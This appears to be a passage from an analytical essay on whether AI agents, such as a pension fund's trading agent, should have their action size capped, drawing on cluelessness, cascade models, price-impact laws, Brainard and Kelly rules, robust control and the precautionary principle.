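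If every unpredicted effect of a large sale were like this, the expected harm would be zero and the first half of P2 would be false. But Greaves distinguishes this *simple* cluelessness from a *complex* kind, in which people have some reasons to think that one action's unforeseeable effects will tend to be much better than another's, some reasons to think the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them. Her example is a charity that gives out bed nets against malaria. Saving children changes the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that this is good and that it is bad. Those arguments aren't symmetrical, so we can't assume that they balance.

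Friederich (2025), in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, traces the difference between simple and complex cluelessness to how easily a causal link breaks. Simple cluelessness usually involves fragile links, like the one between the old lady and the dictator, which depends on countless coincidences. Complex cluelessness usually involves robust links, like the one between a light switch and its light, which holds whatever the weather. Automatic sell instructions are a robust link because they trigger at a set price no matter who is at work that day, and there is no equally plausible way for the fund to trigger them by not selling. A large sale can also do good through a robust link, for example by bringing an inflated price closer to what the company is worth, so the fund's agent faces complex cluelessness.

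Complex cluelessness alone does not justify a cap. Greaves suggests that someone facing it might hold a set of probability estimates instead of a single one. The most permissive rule she considers allows any action unless some alternative does better on every estimate in the set. The large sale does best on some estimates and a small one does best on others, so the rule allows both.

Friederich adds that people can investigate robust side effects one at a time. The charity evaluator GiveWell did this for bed nets. It looked at insecticide resistance, damage to local net sellers, unequal treatment and the loss of skilled workers from other jobs, and concluded that none was likely to outweigh the benefits. This is much harder for interventions without a track record, such as reflecting sunlight to cool the planet, and Friederich thinks that ambitious attempts to shape the distant future are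 prone to backfire for this reason. An order of unprecedented size also lacks a track record, so by his argument its side effects are hard to predict, but it doesn't follow that they are bad on balance.

### More ways to break than to improve

People usually expect unpredicted effects to be harmful because a working system has more ways to get worse than to get better. Richard Dawkins made this point about radios and genetic mutations in 1995, and DBx (2018) quotes him on the blog *Cafe Hayek* and extends the point to human society.

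The statistician Ronald Fisher had already put the idea into geometry. Picture an organism as a point in a space with one dimension for each of its n traits, at distance d from the best possible point. A random change moves it a distance r in a random direction. As *Fisher's Model*, a page from the University of Texas, explains, a very small change is as likely to help as to harm. The chance of improvement falls as the change grows, and it falls sooner for an organism that is already well adapted. When n is large, the chance is roughly

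1 − Φ(r√n / 2d)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 100 traits and d = 1, a change of size 0.02 helps 46% of the time, a change of size 0.2 helps 16% of the time, and a change of size 0.4 helps 2% of the time.

In the same picture, both halves of P2 follow if harm is the square of the distance from the best point. Suppose an organism starts at distance d, and a change of size r moves it at angle θ to the line from that point. Harm is then d² + 2dr cos θ + r². Averaged over all directions, the middle term is zero, just as expected effects cancel in Greaves's simple cases. A random change therefore adds r² to harm on average, so a change ten times as large adds a hundred times as much. This is true wherever the organism starts, but only if harm rises more steeply the farther the organism is from the best point.

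The fund chooses its orders to get a good price, and only their side effects are undirected. Even well-aimed changes often fail, as companies have learned by testing changes to their websites on some of their users. *Towards Continuous Compounding Effects and Agile Practices in Educational Experimentation* (2021) reports that about 70% of promising ideas failed to improve the measure they were meant to improve, and 80–90% in well-optimised systems. Many of these failures presumably had no effect, so we can infer little about harm from the figures. But the higher failure rate in well-optimised systems fits Fisher's model. So does the industry wisdom in *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (2024) that most ideas have little effect on an optimised product, while many greatly improve an unoptimised one.

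So the argument is weaker for a system that works badly or whose best state keeps changing. In Fisher's original setting, more complex organisms adapt in smaller steps, but *Fisher's Geometric Model with a Moving Optimum* finds that greater complexity leads to larger steps when the optimum moves. Similarly, if a company has just announced terrible results, its old share price is wrong, and a large sale may correct it sooner than many small ones.

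### The reversal test

If a larger footprint is more dangerous, a smaller one should be safer, which raises the question of why today's level of activity is not already too high. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) proposes a way to check arguments of this kind. People who think it would be bad to increase some quantity are asked whether it would be good to reduce it. If they think that would also be bad, they are claiming that the present value is a local optimum, where a small change in either direction makes things worse. Few values are local optima, so they need to explain why this one is. Without an explanation, it is reasonable to suspect status quo bias, an unjustified preference for whatever already exists.

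One of Bostrom and Ord's examples of status quo bias is a survey in which Californian electricity customers chose among six combinations of reliability and price. About 60% of those with very reliable power preferred the combination they already had, as did 58% of those with much less reliable power. Fewer than 6% of each group preferred the other group's combination.

Someone who wants to cap agents at the size of today's largest orders could concede that those orders are already too large, whoever places them. That is consistent, but it would mean shrinking human trading as well, which few supporters of caps want. Those who don't want that would have to explain what is special about today's level.

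Of the possible explanations Bostrom and Ord discuss, adaptation is the most useful here. They accept that evolution has probably brought the ratio of heart size to body size close to its best value. People similarly adapt to the disturbances they are used to. Investors may set their automatic instructions to trigger at a 1% fall because ordinary orders never move the price that far. The market is then unprepared for an order that does. But investors can change their instructions within days once larger orders become common. Adaptation is therefore a reason to let footprints grow slowly, but a poor reason to freeze them. The burden of adjusting to a new level supports the same conclusion, because people bear it once and keep the benefits.

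An appeal to risk doesn't support P2. Bostrom and Ord point out that surprises can also be good, so uncertainty favours the status quo only if the expected losses exceed the expected gains, which is what the first half of P2 is supposed to establish.

They also concede, in a footnote, that the test is less decisive for very large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely than a narrow one to contain a local optimum. It is hard to explain why orders of 100,000 shares should be fine and orders of 110,000 too large, but the best size could easily lie somewhere between 100,000 and 4 million. So the reversal test is a good objection to a cap at exactly today's level but a weak one to a cap several times higher.

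### Cascades and convex harm

Harm is convex when doubling an action more than doubles the harm. If harm equals an action's size raised to the power k, splitting the action into m equal, separate parts divides the total harm by m^(k−1). In the earlier example of forty sales, k was 2, so splitting divided the harm by 40. If k is less than 1, splitting increases the harm.

Cascades are the main reason to expect k to be above 1. Suppose each failure causes R others on average. One failure leads to R more, those lead to R² more, and so on. As long as R is below 1, the expected total is

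1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R)

An R of 0.5 gives 2 failures, 0.9 gives 10 and 0.99 gives 100, so a small rise in R adds many more failures when R is close to 1.

If R is fixed, the formula makes expected harm proportional to the size of the action, so an action that starts two failures leads to twice the expected total of an action that starts one. Harm grows faster than size only if larger actions also raise R. They plausibly do, since each power line that disconnects leaves the others with less spare capacity, and each fall in price brings more investors close to the point at which they sell. Suppose that an action of size x starts x failures and also sets R to x/100. The expected total is then x/(1 − x/100), which is about 11 failures for size 10, 100 for size 50 and 900 for size 90, so an 80% increase in size from 50 to 90 multiplies the expected harm by nine.

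A short record does not give a reliable estimate of R, the average number of further failures that each failure directly causes. If that number follows a Poisson distribution with R = 0.9, 41% of initial failures cause no others. The average cascade contains 10 failures, but the standard deviation is 30. Most cascades are small and a few are huge, as with recorded blackouts, so an operator who has seen only small ones may badly underestimate the danger.

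At the other extreme, a larger action can't make a cascade any worse once every investor with an automatic instruction to sell has sold, or the whole grid has lost power.

### May's stability condition

Supporters of P2 sometimes appeal to a result in ecology about what makes complex systems unstable. In the early 1970s, most ecologists thought that intricate ecosystems were stable because they were intricate. Robert May argued the opposite in 1972 by treating the interactions between species as random numbers. Thorne (2026), in *Will a Large Complex System be Stable?*, restates his condition. An ecosystem recovers from small disturbances if

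d > σ√(nC)

where n is the number of species, C is the probability that any two of them interact, σ is the typical strength of an interaction, and d is how strongly each species limits its own numbers. With d = 1, σ = 0.5 and C = 0.1, stability ends at 40 species. By analogy, an agent that trades in many markets at once adds links between them, which raises C, and an agent that trades in larger amounts may raise σ.

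May intended the random ecosystem as a starting point. According to *Lecture notes on random matrix theory* (2026), his paper was something of a polemic, and he urged ecologists to look for the "devious strategies of nature" that keep real systems stable, of which they found several. Allesina and Tang showed in *Stability Criteria for Complex Ecosystems* (2011) that the limit in the example above rises from 40 species to about 300 if the interactions are between predators and prey, so that one species gains where the other loses. In *No complexity–stability relationship in empirical ecosystems* (2016), Jacquet, Moritz and colleagues analysed 116 real food webs and found that stability was unrelated to the number of species, the density of links or the strength of interactions. When they scrambled the webs on a computer, removing the typical pattern of many weak interactions and a few strong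 ones reduced stability the most, and May's negative relationship between complexity and stability reappeared.

May's result does not hold for all random systems. *Complexity-stability relationships in competitive disordered dynamical systems* (2024) shows that some become more stable as they grow and their interactions strengthen. But experiments with bacteria support his general idea. In *Collective dynamical regimes predict invasion success and impacts in microbial communities* (2025), Hu, Barbier and colleagues report that as they increased the number of species and the strength of competition, their communities went from a steady state to partial extinction and then to persistent fluctuations. Strong interactions also made it harder for a new species to establish itself, but those that succeeded changed the community more. P2 concerns disturbances of this kind, which rarely take hold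 but do great damage when they do.

May's condition covers only small disturbances, so it still can't be used to work out how harm grows with their size. It is more useful for judging whether actions are separate. Thorne describes a way to calculate a rate α such that disturbances die away at least as fast as e^(−αt). If they die away at exactly that rate and α is 0.1 per minute, about 5% of a disturbance is left after half an hour, so ten sales half an hour apart are nearly separate. If α is 0.01 per minute, which is closer to the edge of stability, 74% is left when the next sale arrives, so the ten sales act much more like a single large one.

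### The square-root law

The best-measured effect of size in any of these systems is price impact, the average amount by which an order moves the price against the trader, and it grows more slowly than the order. It grows roughly with the square root of the order's size, so an order twice as large moves the price only about 41% further.

Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, tested this rule on every account trading on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from January 2012 to November 2019. Traders usually split a large order into many small ones, so Sato and Kanazawa treated each unbroken run of purchases or sales by one trader as a single order. They then fitted

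price move / daily volatility = c × (order size / daily volume)^δ

to each stock with more than 100,000 such orders. A change in the exchange's trading system divided the data in two, and counting each period separately gave them 2,299 estimates of δ. The average was 0.489, with a standard deviation of 0.071. When they applied the same method to simulated prices in which δ was exactly 0.5, they also got 0.489, so the small shortfall comes from the method. Estimates for 1,293 individual traders averaged 0.493. With their average c of 0.842, an order for 1% of a day's volume in a stock with a daily volatility of 2% moves the price by about 0.17%, close to what the pension fund's agent has learned to expect.

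A common explanation is that few buy orders wait just below the current price and more wait at lower prices. If their number rises in proportion to the distance from the current price, a seller who pushes the price down by x has found buyers for an amount proportional to x², so the fall is proportional to the square root of the amount sold. *The "double" square-root law* (2025) offers evidence from Tokyo for this kind of mechanical explanation, although many economists think that prices move because orders reveal information. The paper also finds that the impact of each small order fades with the inverse square root of time, so it takes a hundred times as long to fall to a tenth. At that rate, the effects of sales made on the same day usually overlap.

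A fund selling shares loses the price move on every share, so if the move grows with the square root of the order's size, the total cost grows with size to the power 1.5. Doubling the order then multiplies the cost by about 2.8. The fund's loss therefore grows faster than the order, even though the price impact grows more slowly. But most of that loss is a gain to whoever bought the shares cheaply, so it is weak evidence that large orders harm the market as a whole.

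### How a rare crash can hide in the average

The square-root rule describes a market in which a falling price attracts more and more buyers. Automatic selling reverses this by making a falling price produce more sellers. If that happens rarely, it will barely affect the average.

Suppose an order for 4 million shares has a 1% chance of starting a 20% crash, and an order for 100,000 has none. Without a crash, the large order lowers the price by 1.26% and the small one by 0.2%. With the crash included, the average fall after the large order is 0.99 × 1.26% + 0.01 × 20%, or about 1.45%. A researcher who fitted a power law to these two orders would get an exponent of 0.54 instead of 0.50. That difference is smaller than the ordinary variation in the exponent between stocks in Tokyo.

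The 1% chance of a crash raises the expected harm far more than it raises the average price fall. If harm is the square of the price fall, then without the crash the large order, which is 40 times the size of the small one, does 40 times the harm, so splitting it would achieve nothing. With the chance of a crash, it does about 140 times the harm. Real trading records may also understate the danger, because traders prefer to place large orders when buyers are plentiful and can stop if the price starts to move against them.

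The result in this example depends on the small order carrying *no* risk of a crash. If it carried a proportional share of the large order's risk, or one chance in 4,000, forty small orders would be about as likely to cause a crash as one large order. The small order carries no risk because it moves the price by only 0.2%, which is below the 1% threshold that triggers the instructions, provided that the price has recovered from the previous order and other agents are not selling at the same moment.

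P2 therefore holds for actions larger than other participants have prepared for, in a system that was working reasonably well and recovers between smaller actions. Below that size, unpredicted effects may cancel out, and harm may grow no faster than the action. In a system that is already failing, a large action may be as likely to help as to harm. The pension fund's order meets the conditions if enough investors have left automatic instructions to sell at a 1% fall, but the fund's agent has no record that would show whether they have.

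## How large an action should be when its effect is uncertain

An agent that doesn't know how a market will react to its order might place a smaller one. Economists have studied when this is right, mostly for central banks, which change interest rates without knowing exactly how the economy will respond and can usually correct mistakes later. For now, we assume that agents can also correct their mistakes, so the mistakes are harmful but never permanent.

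### Brainard's rule

Suppose an agent has to cut a city's electricity demand by 10 megawatts by raising the price for customers who can delay their use. Each one-cent rise cuts demand by 1 megawatt on average, but customers may respond more or less strongly. The lines stay overloaded if the cut is too small, and power is wasted if it is too large. The agent treats errors of the same size in either direction as equally bad, and measures its loss as the square of the difference between the actual cut and 10 megawatts.

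Brainard (1967), in *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*, analysed this kind of problem. Let y* be the change the agent wants and x the size of its action, and let each unit of action have a mean effect a with variance s². The expected loss is

(y* − ax)² + s²x²

The first term is the square of the average miss, and the second is the variance of the result, which grows with the square of the action. Setting the derivative with respect to x to zero gives the best action:

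x = a·y*/(a² + s²)

With y* = 10 and a = 1, the agent should raise the price by 10 cents if it is certain of the response, by 8 cents if s is 0.5 and by 5 cents if s is 1. When s is 0.5, a rise of 10 cents would hit the target on average, with an expected loss of 25. A rise of 8 cents would fall short by 2 megawatts on average, but its expected loss would be lower, at 4 + 16 = 20.

The economist and former central banker Alan Blinder summarised the rule as being to work out the best policy while ignoring uncertainty, "and then do less". According to *The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy* (1999), he thought the rule "extremely wise" but admitted that it does not hold in every model.

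The best size for an action depends on what the agent is uncertain about. If the weather randomly adds or removes 3 megawatts of demand whatever the agent does, the expected loss rises by 9 for every possible x, and the best x stays the same. The Bank of England's *Monetary policy and uncertainty* (1999) credits this result to the economist Henri Theil. An agent that cannot forecast a market may therefore have no reason to trade less, provided it knows how its own trades affect the market.

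Uncertainty about the present state of the system can matter more. If a share price falls because of bad news, an agent trying to steady the market should leave it alone, but if it falls because of a brief panic, the agent should buy. When the agent can't tell which has happened, it should buy some, but less than it would in a known panic. The Bank of England article describes the same problem for a central bank that can't tell whether its latest figures reflect rising demand or a measurement error.

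Brainard also noted exceptions to his rule. An action that works best when outside events are pushing the outcome the wrong way acts partly as insurance, so the best amount can be larger than it would be if its effect were certain.

### Why the rule does not set a ceiling

Brainard's formula reduces every action by the same proportion, which depends only on s/a, the uncertainty relative to the average effect. With s = 0.5, an agent that wants to cut demand by 1,000 megawatts should still use 80% of the full price rise, the same share as for a 10-megawatt cut. For the formula to reduce an order from 4 million shares to 100,000, s would have to be more than six times a. Estimates for real economies imply much smaller reductions. The Bank of England article reports that when Brian Sack allowed for this kind of uncertainty in a model of the US economy, the best response to shocks became only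 somewhat smaller.

The formula also limits each step more than the total. After a price rise of 8 cents, an average of 2 megawatts remains to be cut. The agent can then aim to cut 80% of that, and after three rounds the average shortfall is less than 0.1 megawatts. *Partial Adjustment As Optimal Response in a Dynamic Brainard Model* shows that such gradual adjustment is the best policy when Brainard's problem extends over time. This supports limiting how fast an agent acts, since it may eventually do as much as it would have under certainty.

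Once an agent goes beyond anything in its record, s plausibly grows with the size of the action, which makes the limit on the action closer to a cap. Suppose that s is proportional to the price rise, at 0.5 for 5 cents and 1 for 10 cents. The expected loss becomes (y* − x)² + 0.01x⁴. The best rise is then about 6 cents when the target is 10 megawatts and about 36 cents when it is 1,000, so the best rise is only about six times as large for a target a hundred times as large.

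But the agent has to know s, or how it grows. *Caution and gradualism in monetary policy under uncertainty* distinguishes the measurable risks that Brainard analysed from deeper uncertainty about which model is correct. The pension fund's agent can estimate s for orders like those it has already placed, but it has no estimate for an order of 4 million shares. If it uses the estimate from its small orders, the formula will reduce the large order too little.

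### The Kelly rule

In Brainard's model, each missed target causes a separate loss. Caution matters more when losses compound, because each loss then reduces what the agent has left to work with.

John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, studied a gambler who can bet any fraction f of his wealth at even odds, over and over again. The gambler wins each bet with probability q and loses with probability p = 1 − q. In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (1956), Kelly showed that his wealth grows in the long run at the rate

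G = q log(1 + f) + p log(1 − f)

The derivative, q/(1 + f) − p/(1 − f), is zero when f = q − p. A gambler with a 60% chance of winning should therefore stake 20% of his wealth each time.

Staking everything on each bet would give a higher average, but that average is a poor guide to how much to stake. After ten even-money bets with a 60% chance of winning, gamblers who stake everything have, on average, 6.2 times their original wealth, but more than 99% of them have nothing. The average comes entirely from the few who win all ten.

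*The Kelly Criterion* describes a gambler who starts with $100 and can make 300 bets on a coin, each with a 60% chance of winning. Betting $1 each time earns him $60 on average. The table shows his final wealth if he instead bets a fixed fraction of his current wealth each time and wins exactly 180 bets.

| Stake | True chance 60% | True chance 55% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1,400 | $310 |
| 10% | $9,100 | $450 |
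| 20% | $42,000 | $96 |
| 30% | $8,300 | $0.77 |
| 40% | $48 | less than one cent |

With a 60% chance of winning, growth turns negative once the stake passes about 39%, even though every bet still has a positive expected return. The gambler can also lose money by applying the formula to a wrong estimate of his chances. If he believes his chance is 60% when it is really 55%, he stakes 20% and ends up with slightly less than he started with.

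This is why many gamblers and investors stake less than the formula gives. If the true chance of winning is 60%, half the Kelly stake still produces about three quarters of the best growth rate, and if the true chance is 55%, that same stake is exactly right. Staking too much is worse than staking too little by the same amount, especially when the error is large.

However, an error that is equally likely in either direction does not lower the best stake. G is linear in q, so a gambler who thinks his chance of winning is equally likely to be 55% or 65% still gets the highest expected growth by staking 20%. The case for staking less depends on the estimate being too high more often than too low, or on wanting protection from bad runs. Agents have reason to expect overestimates, because an agent that picks the best-looking of thousands of possible trades will tend to pick those whose chances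 it has overestimated, unless it corrects for this.

Kelly also noted that the rule does not apply if the gambler's wife lets him bet one dollar a week and he cannot reinvest his winnings. He should then bet the whole dollar on whatever has the highest expected return, because a loss this week does not reduce what he can bet next week. Similarly, an agent has much less reason to hold back if the damage from its mistakes disappears before its next action than if each mistake leaves fewer buyers in the market.

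Like Brainard's rule, Kelly's rule sets no fixed ceiling. The best stake is a fraction of wealth, so a gambler with a hundred times as much money should bet a hundred times as much. At a 90% chance of winning, the fraction rises to 80%. The rule assumes the bets don't change the odds, but a large trader can move prices against itself.

### When ignorance calls for a larger action

Return to the 10-megawatt overload, but suppose the agent now knows exactly how customers will respond, with each cent cutting demand by 1 megawatt. What it doesn't know is what will happen to any overload it leaves in place. Over the next hour, hot weather and failing equipment may multiply the remaining overload by a factor ρ, with mean m and variance v. Raising prices also has a cost, which grows with the square of the rise. If both costs have the same weight, the expected loss is

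x² + (m² + v)(10 − x)²

and the best action is

x = 10(m² + v)/(1 + m² + v)

If m is 1 and the agent is certain about ρ, it should raise the price by 5 cents. The best rise is 5.6 cents if the standard deviation of ρ is 0.5, and 6.7 cents if it is 1. More uncertainty justifies a *larger* action here because ρ multiplies what the agent leaves undone, so doing more reduces the variance. Brainard's problem favors a smaller action because the unknown number there multiplies what the agent does.

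Söderström (2002), in *Monetary Policy with Uncertain Parameters*, found that a central bank unsure how persistent inflation is may do best to respond more aggressively, because this reduces its uncertainty about future inflation. Uncertainty about the other parameters in the model made the best response smaller. *Uncertainty About the Persistence of Inflation* traces the result about persistence to work by Roger Craine in 1979, and later economists confirmed it in more complicated models.

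Agents will often face both kinds of uncertainty. In the electricity example, suppose the standard deviation of ρ is 1 and the agent is again unsure, independently of ρ, how customers respond to price. The two effects cancel when s is about 0.7, and the agent should raise the price by 5 cents, as it would if it had no uncertainty. It should raise the price by less if s is higher and by more if s is lower. Uncertainty alone therefore doesn't mean that an agent should act less. The agent has to compare its uncertainty about the effects of acting with its uncertainty about the effects of waiting.

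### Planning for the worst case

An agent that cannot assign probabilities at all can use robust control, a method economists borrowed from engineering, to choose the action whose worst possible result is least bad. This can lead to caution, as people often assume, but it can also lead to more forceful action.

In the last example, suppose the agent knows only that ρ lies between 0.5 and 1.5. For any overload it leaves, the worst case is ρ = 1.5. To plan for that case, it should raise the price by 6.9 cents, instead of the 5 cents that would be best if it knew that ρ was 1.

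Giannoni's *Does Model Uncertainty Justify Caution?* (2002) found a similar result for a central bank that knows only a range for how strongly spending responds to interest rates and a range for how strongly prices respond to spending. Giannoni looked for the interest rate rule that does best when the values in those ranges are the worst possible for it. Unless shocks are very persistent, the worst case is an economy in which both responses are strong. Shocks then do more damage, but changes in interest rates also have more effect. Because the bank dislikes moving interest rates, it offsets only part of each shock even when it knows both strengths. The extra damage therefore outweighs the extra control, and the best rule responds more strongly to inflation and output than it would if the bank knew both strengths.

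Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent reached similar conclusions by allowing any distortion of the model up to a certain size, whereas Giannoni varied particular numbers in it. In related work, Sargent assumed that a central bank does not know how long shocks will last. In the worst case, they last longer than expected, which again makes a weak response harmful.

Worst-case planning does not always lead to a larger action. Suppose that raising the price does no harm in itself, and that the electricity agent knows only that each cent will cut demand by between 0.5 and 1.5 megawatts. A rise of 10 cents would miss its target by at most 5 megawatts in either direction, and any other rise could miss by more. The agent would choose the same rise under certainty, so planning for the worst removes Brainard's caution here but doesn't push the rise above that level.

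Customers might read a price rise as a sign of a coming shortage and charge their cars at once, which would increase demand. Suppose each cent might cut demand by as much as 2.5 megawatts or raise it by as much as 0.5. Any price rise could then push the overload above 10 megawatts, so the worst-case planner leaves the price alone. An agent that follows Brainard's rule and considers every response in the range equally likely would still raise the price by 5.7 cents.

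The result depends heavily on which possibilities the planner includes. Alexei Onatski and James Stock applied the method to monetary policy in the late 1990s and found mostly forceful rules but some cautious ones. Later work on rules that suit many models at once has also had mixed results. Pearlman (2019) found that the best rule across several models was more aggressive than the best rule for any one of them, but also more gradual. SUERF's *Monetary policy rules* found that model uncertainty called for extra caution when policymakers wanted to stabilise inflation and output over cycles of particular lengths.

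### How central banks use these results

Central bankers generally treat Brainard's rule as a sensible default that they should sometimes abandon. In *Monetary Policy in a Changing Economy*, Powell (2018), then chair of the US Federal Reserve, compared it to starting with a smaller dose of a medicine whose strength is unknown. He named two cases in which doing too little does more harm than doing too much. One is when a financial crisis or another severe event threatens. The other is when people begin to lose confidence that inflation will return to its target, since a weak response could increase their doubts.

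A central bank's caution can also affect what people expect of it. Dupraz, Guilloux-Nefussi and Penalver (2019), in *A Pitfall of Cautiousness in Monetary Policy*, call Brainard's rule wise for policy in general but argue that it biases central banks towards caution. If businesses expect a central bank to offset only part of a rise in inflation, they raise their own prices more, which leaves the bank with more inflation to fight. A large agent could face a similar problem if other participants know it will always do less than the situation requires.

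Policymakers still disagree about when to make an exception. Williams (2013), in *A Defense of Moderation in Monetary Policy*, argued for moderation even in the severe slump after the 2008 financial crisis, because the effects of policy were uncertain. When inflation surged in 2022, Isabel Schnabel of the European Central Bank called for forceful action even at the risk of lower growth and higher unemployment (The Hill). The ECB (2025) has since committed to "appropriately forceful or persistent" action whether inflation is too high or too low.

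Central bank officials now use the distinction between uncertain effects and uncertain persistence to explain their decisions. Lorie Logan (2025), president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, said that small steps can be best when policymakers don't know how much stimulus an interest rate cut will provide, partly because they can learn from each step. She said that when they don't know how long inflation shocks will last, it can be best to move more aggressively than they would under certainty. In *Reserve Bank of India's role in India's growth and navigating global challenges*, Sanjay Malhotra (2026), the bank's governor, lists Brainard's rule among its guiding principles and inflation persistence among the exceptions to it.

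Yet his bank does not always act when it is unsure how long a shock will last. In *Monetary policy in a time of heightened uncertainty* (May 2026), written during an energy shock of unknown duration, Malhotra favoured waiting to see whether higher prices spread through the economy. Raising interest rates early would have reduced growth needlessly if the shock soon passed. Waiting makes sense when new information arrives quickly and the bank can still catch up. The simple model of persistence leaves this out because it gives the agent only one chance to act.

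### Which kinds of ignorance justify a smaller action

The pension fund's agent doesn't know whether a large order will set off automatic selling, or how far the price will fall for other reasons while it waits. The first uncertainty grows with the number of shares it sells and the second with the number it keeps, so reducing one increases the other. If the company is about to report its results, the second may be larger, and the agent should sell faster than it would if it knew the future price. On an ordinary day the risk of waiting is small, so not knowing how the market will respond is a good reason to split the order.

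P1 concerns ignorance of the effects of an agent's own large actions, so it supports the cautious side of this comparison, most strongly when the agent doesn't know whether its action will help or harm. Doing nothing is best if the mean effect a is zero in Brainard's formula, or if the chance of winning is 50% in Kelly's. A worst-case planner who thinks the action might backfire may also choose to do nothing. An agent that knows the direction of an action's effect but not its strength should usually act in smaller steps and learn from each one.

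As long as losses are recoverable, the best size for an action depends on how large the problem is, how much the agent knows and how much harm waiting would do. A fixed cap that ignored all three would sometimes keep the agent's action far smaller than it should be. Such a cap would be easier to defend where uncertainty rises steeply beyond the agent's record, or where a single mistake could cause a loss from which the system cannot recover.

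## Irreversible harm and the precautionary principle

According to P3, large actions cause some harms that nobody can undo. This is almost certainly true, but many irreversible harms are minor. If the pension fund's order pushes a share price down by 20% and the price recovers within a week, an investor who sold at the bottom has still taken a loss that nobody will reverse. Few people would restrict trading just to prevent such losses, so P3 needs to cover worse harms.

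A harm can be costly but reversible, as when a faulty order loses a fund millions and its broker later refunds the money. It is irreversible when nobody can restore what people lost, as when lenders panic at a falling share price and a sound company goes bankrupt. Ruin is a loss from which a system cannot recover, so whether a loss is ruin depends on the system. Bankruptcy ruins the company, for example, but the stock market continues to operate.

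### Why repetition matters

Suppose each of an agent's actions has a 0.1% chance of causing ruin, independently of the others. Its chance of surviving n actions is 0.999ⁿ, which is 37% for 1,000 actions and less than 1% for 5,000. An agent that places 1,000 orders a day would reach 5,000 in five days. If the losses were recoverable, the agent could expect about one per 1,000 orders and might earn enough between them to cover them. After ruin, it can't earn anything more. An agent that judged each order separately could find every one worthwhile and still be almost certain to end in ruin.

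Ruin becomes certain in the long run only if the risk per action doesn't shrink fast enough. If the risk started at 0.1% and the agent learned enough to halve it after every action, its total risk would stay below 0.2% no matter how many actions it took.

### A precautionary principle for ruin

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) argue in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* that if an action might severely harm the public as a whole, its proposers should have to show with near-certainty that it is safe.

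They measure harm as destruction added up over the time it lasts, so they treat ruin, which is permanent, as infinitely bad. On this measure, any probability of ruin above zero carries infinite expected harm, which no finite benefit can outweigh. Repetition also makes ruin more likely. A risk of one in 10,000 per exposure becomes a 63% chance of ruin after 10,000 exposures.

Their next premise is that experience gives no warning of ruin, because the evidence arrives too late to use and no test can reproduce all the conditions an action will meet in a complex system. Their example is the 2008 financial crisis. Data from the calm decades before it reassured people who relied on it, while growing ties between financial firms were making a cascade of failures more likely.

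People can find out in advance, they argue, whether a harm could spread. A pedestrian who misjudges the traffic may die, but the mistake doesn't cause other pedestrians to do the same. That harm is local, whereas a systemic harm passes from one part of a connected system to the next. The distinction matters because connections change how often extremes occur. When events are independent, their total usually has thin tails, meaning that no single event contributes much to it. Body weight has thin tails, since nobody weighs as much as ten average adults. When events reinforce one another, the total can have fat tails, so that one extreme event outweighs all the rest. This is true of wealth, since one person can own more than the poorest two billion.

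Taleb and colleagues reserve the precautionary principle for harms that are both systemic and fat-tailed. For other harms, they recommend ordinary risk management, which weighs risks against benefits. They accept nuclear power in small amounts because its risks are well studied and the damage from an accident, though it can be terrible, stays far below global scale. They would apply the principle to nuclear power in large amounts, because harm grows faster than quantity.

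Taleb and colleagues would severely limit genetically modified crops, even in small amounts. Such crops can breed with wild plants, after which nobody can separate the two. The crops also reach nearly everyone who eats processed food. By 2014, almost 90% of US corn and 94% of US soybeans were genetically modified. In traditional breeding, harmful varieties tend to die out locally before they spread, but companies can introduce an engineered variety across vast areas at once. Taleb and colleagues compare accepting these crops to avoid famine with playing Russian roulette to escape poverty.

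Limiting how much an agent does probably works best against harms that do not copy themselves. Limiting the number of reactors limits the radioactive material that could escape, but a single field of self-spreading plants may be enough to start an invasion. Similarly, a cap on an agent's sell orders limits their effect on a market, at least until they trigger other people's orders. A cap is less useful against rumours or self-copying malware, because a single release can spread.

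### Objections to the principle

Critics of the crop example dispute its biology. The blog post *Nassim Taleb, The Precautionary Principle, and GMOs* (2014) accepts most of the mathematics but argues that ecosystems have many ways of correcting themselves, so even one devastated by invasive species settles into a new balance instead of collapsing. Taleb and colleagues hold that small shocks do no lasting damage to a system that recovers from them, and the post counts genetically modified crops among the small shocks. Forrester's *Criticising Taleb's Precautionary Principle Paper* adds that natural evolution is no safeguard, since it produced the Black Death, which killed 30 to 60% of Europe's population.

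So far, the crop forecast has not come true. Farmers have grown these crops widely since 1996 without any global collapse. In 2016, the US National Academies found no substantiated evidence that food from them was less safe, and no conclusive evidence that they had caused environmental problems. Some weeds and insects have evolved resistance to the chemicals and toxins involved, which is expensive for farmers but far from ruin.

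Taleb and colleagues anticipated this defence. They write that nobody thinks Russian roulette is safe just because the gun didn't fire last time. The arithmetic partly supports them. Thirty years without ruin are strong evidence against an annual risk above about 10%, but an annual risk of 1% would still leave a 74% chance of no ruin in that time. However, they gave no date or probability, so it is hard to say what record would count against them. The failure to find a plausible route from these crops to global ruin is better evidence of safety than the record so far.

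The precautionary principle has influenced courts. *What philosophy can tell us about dealing with uncertainty, systemic risk and potential catastrophe* describes a Philippine Supreme Court ruling as the first to use the principle as a decisive reason for acting against genetically modified crops. The court set that ruling aside in 2016 because the field trials had already finished. In 2024, a Philippine appeals court halted the growing of golden rice, which scientists had modified to reduce vitamin A deficiency.

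In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) argues that a strong precautionary principle forbids regulation, inaction and everything in between, because every option creates some risk to health or the environment. Halting golden rice, for example, has risks for children who lack vitamin A. Sunstein thinks the principle appears to give guidance only because people overlook some of the risks. They mind losses more than missed gains, assume that nature is benign and forget the side effects of regulation. Someone who caps a power-grid agent's footprint because it might cause blackouts could likewise overlook the blackouts it might prevent.

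Taleb and colleagues can answer that inaction usually risks only local harm. That answer works for many decisions, but Forrester, drawing on the physicist David Deutsch, argues that existing knowledge contains errors that could destroy civilisation. If so, slowing innovation can lead to ruin too.

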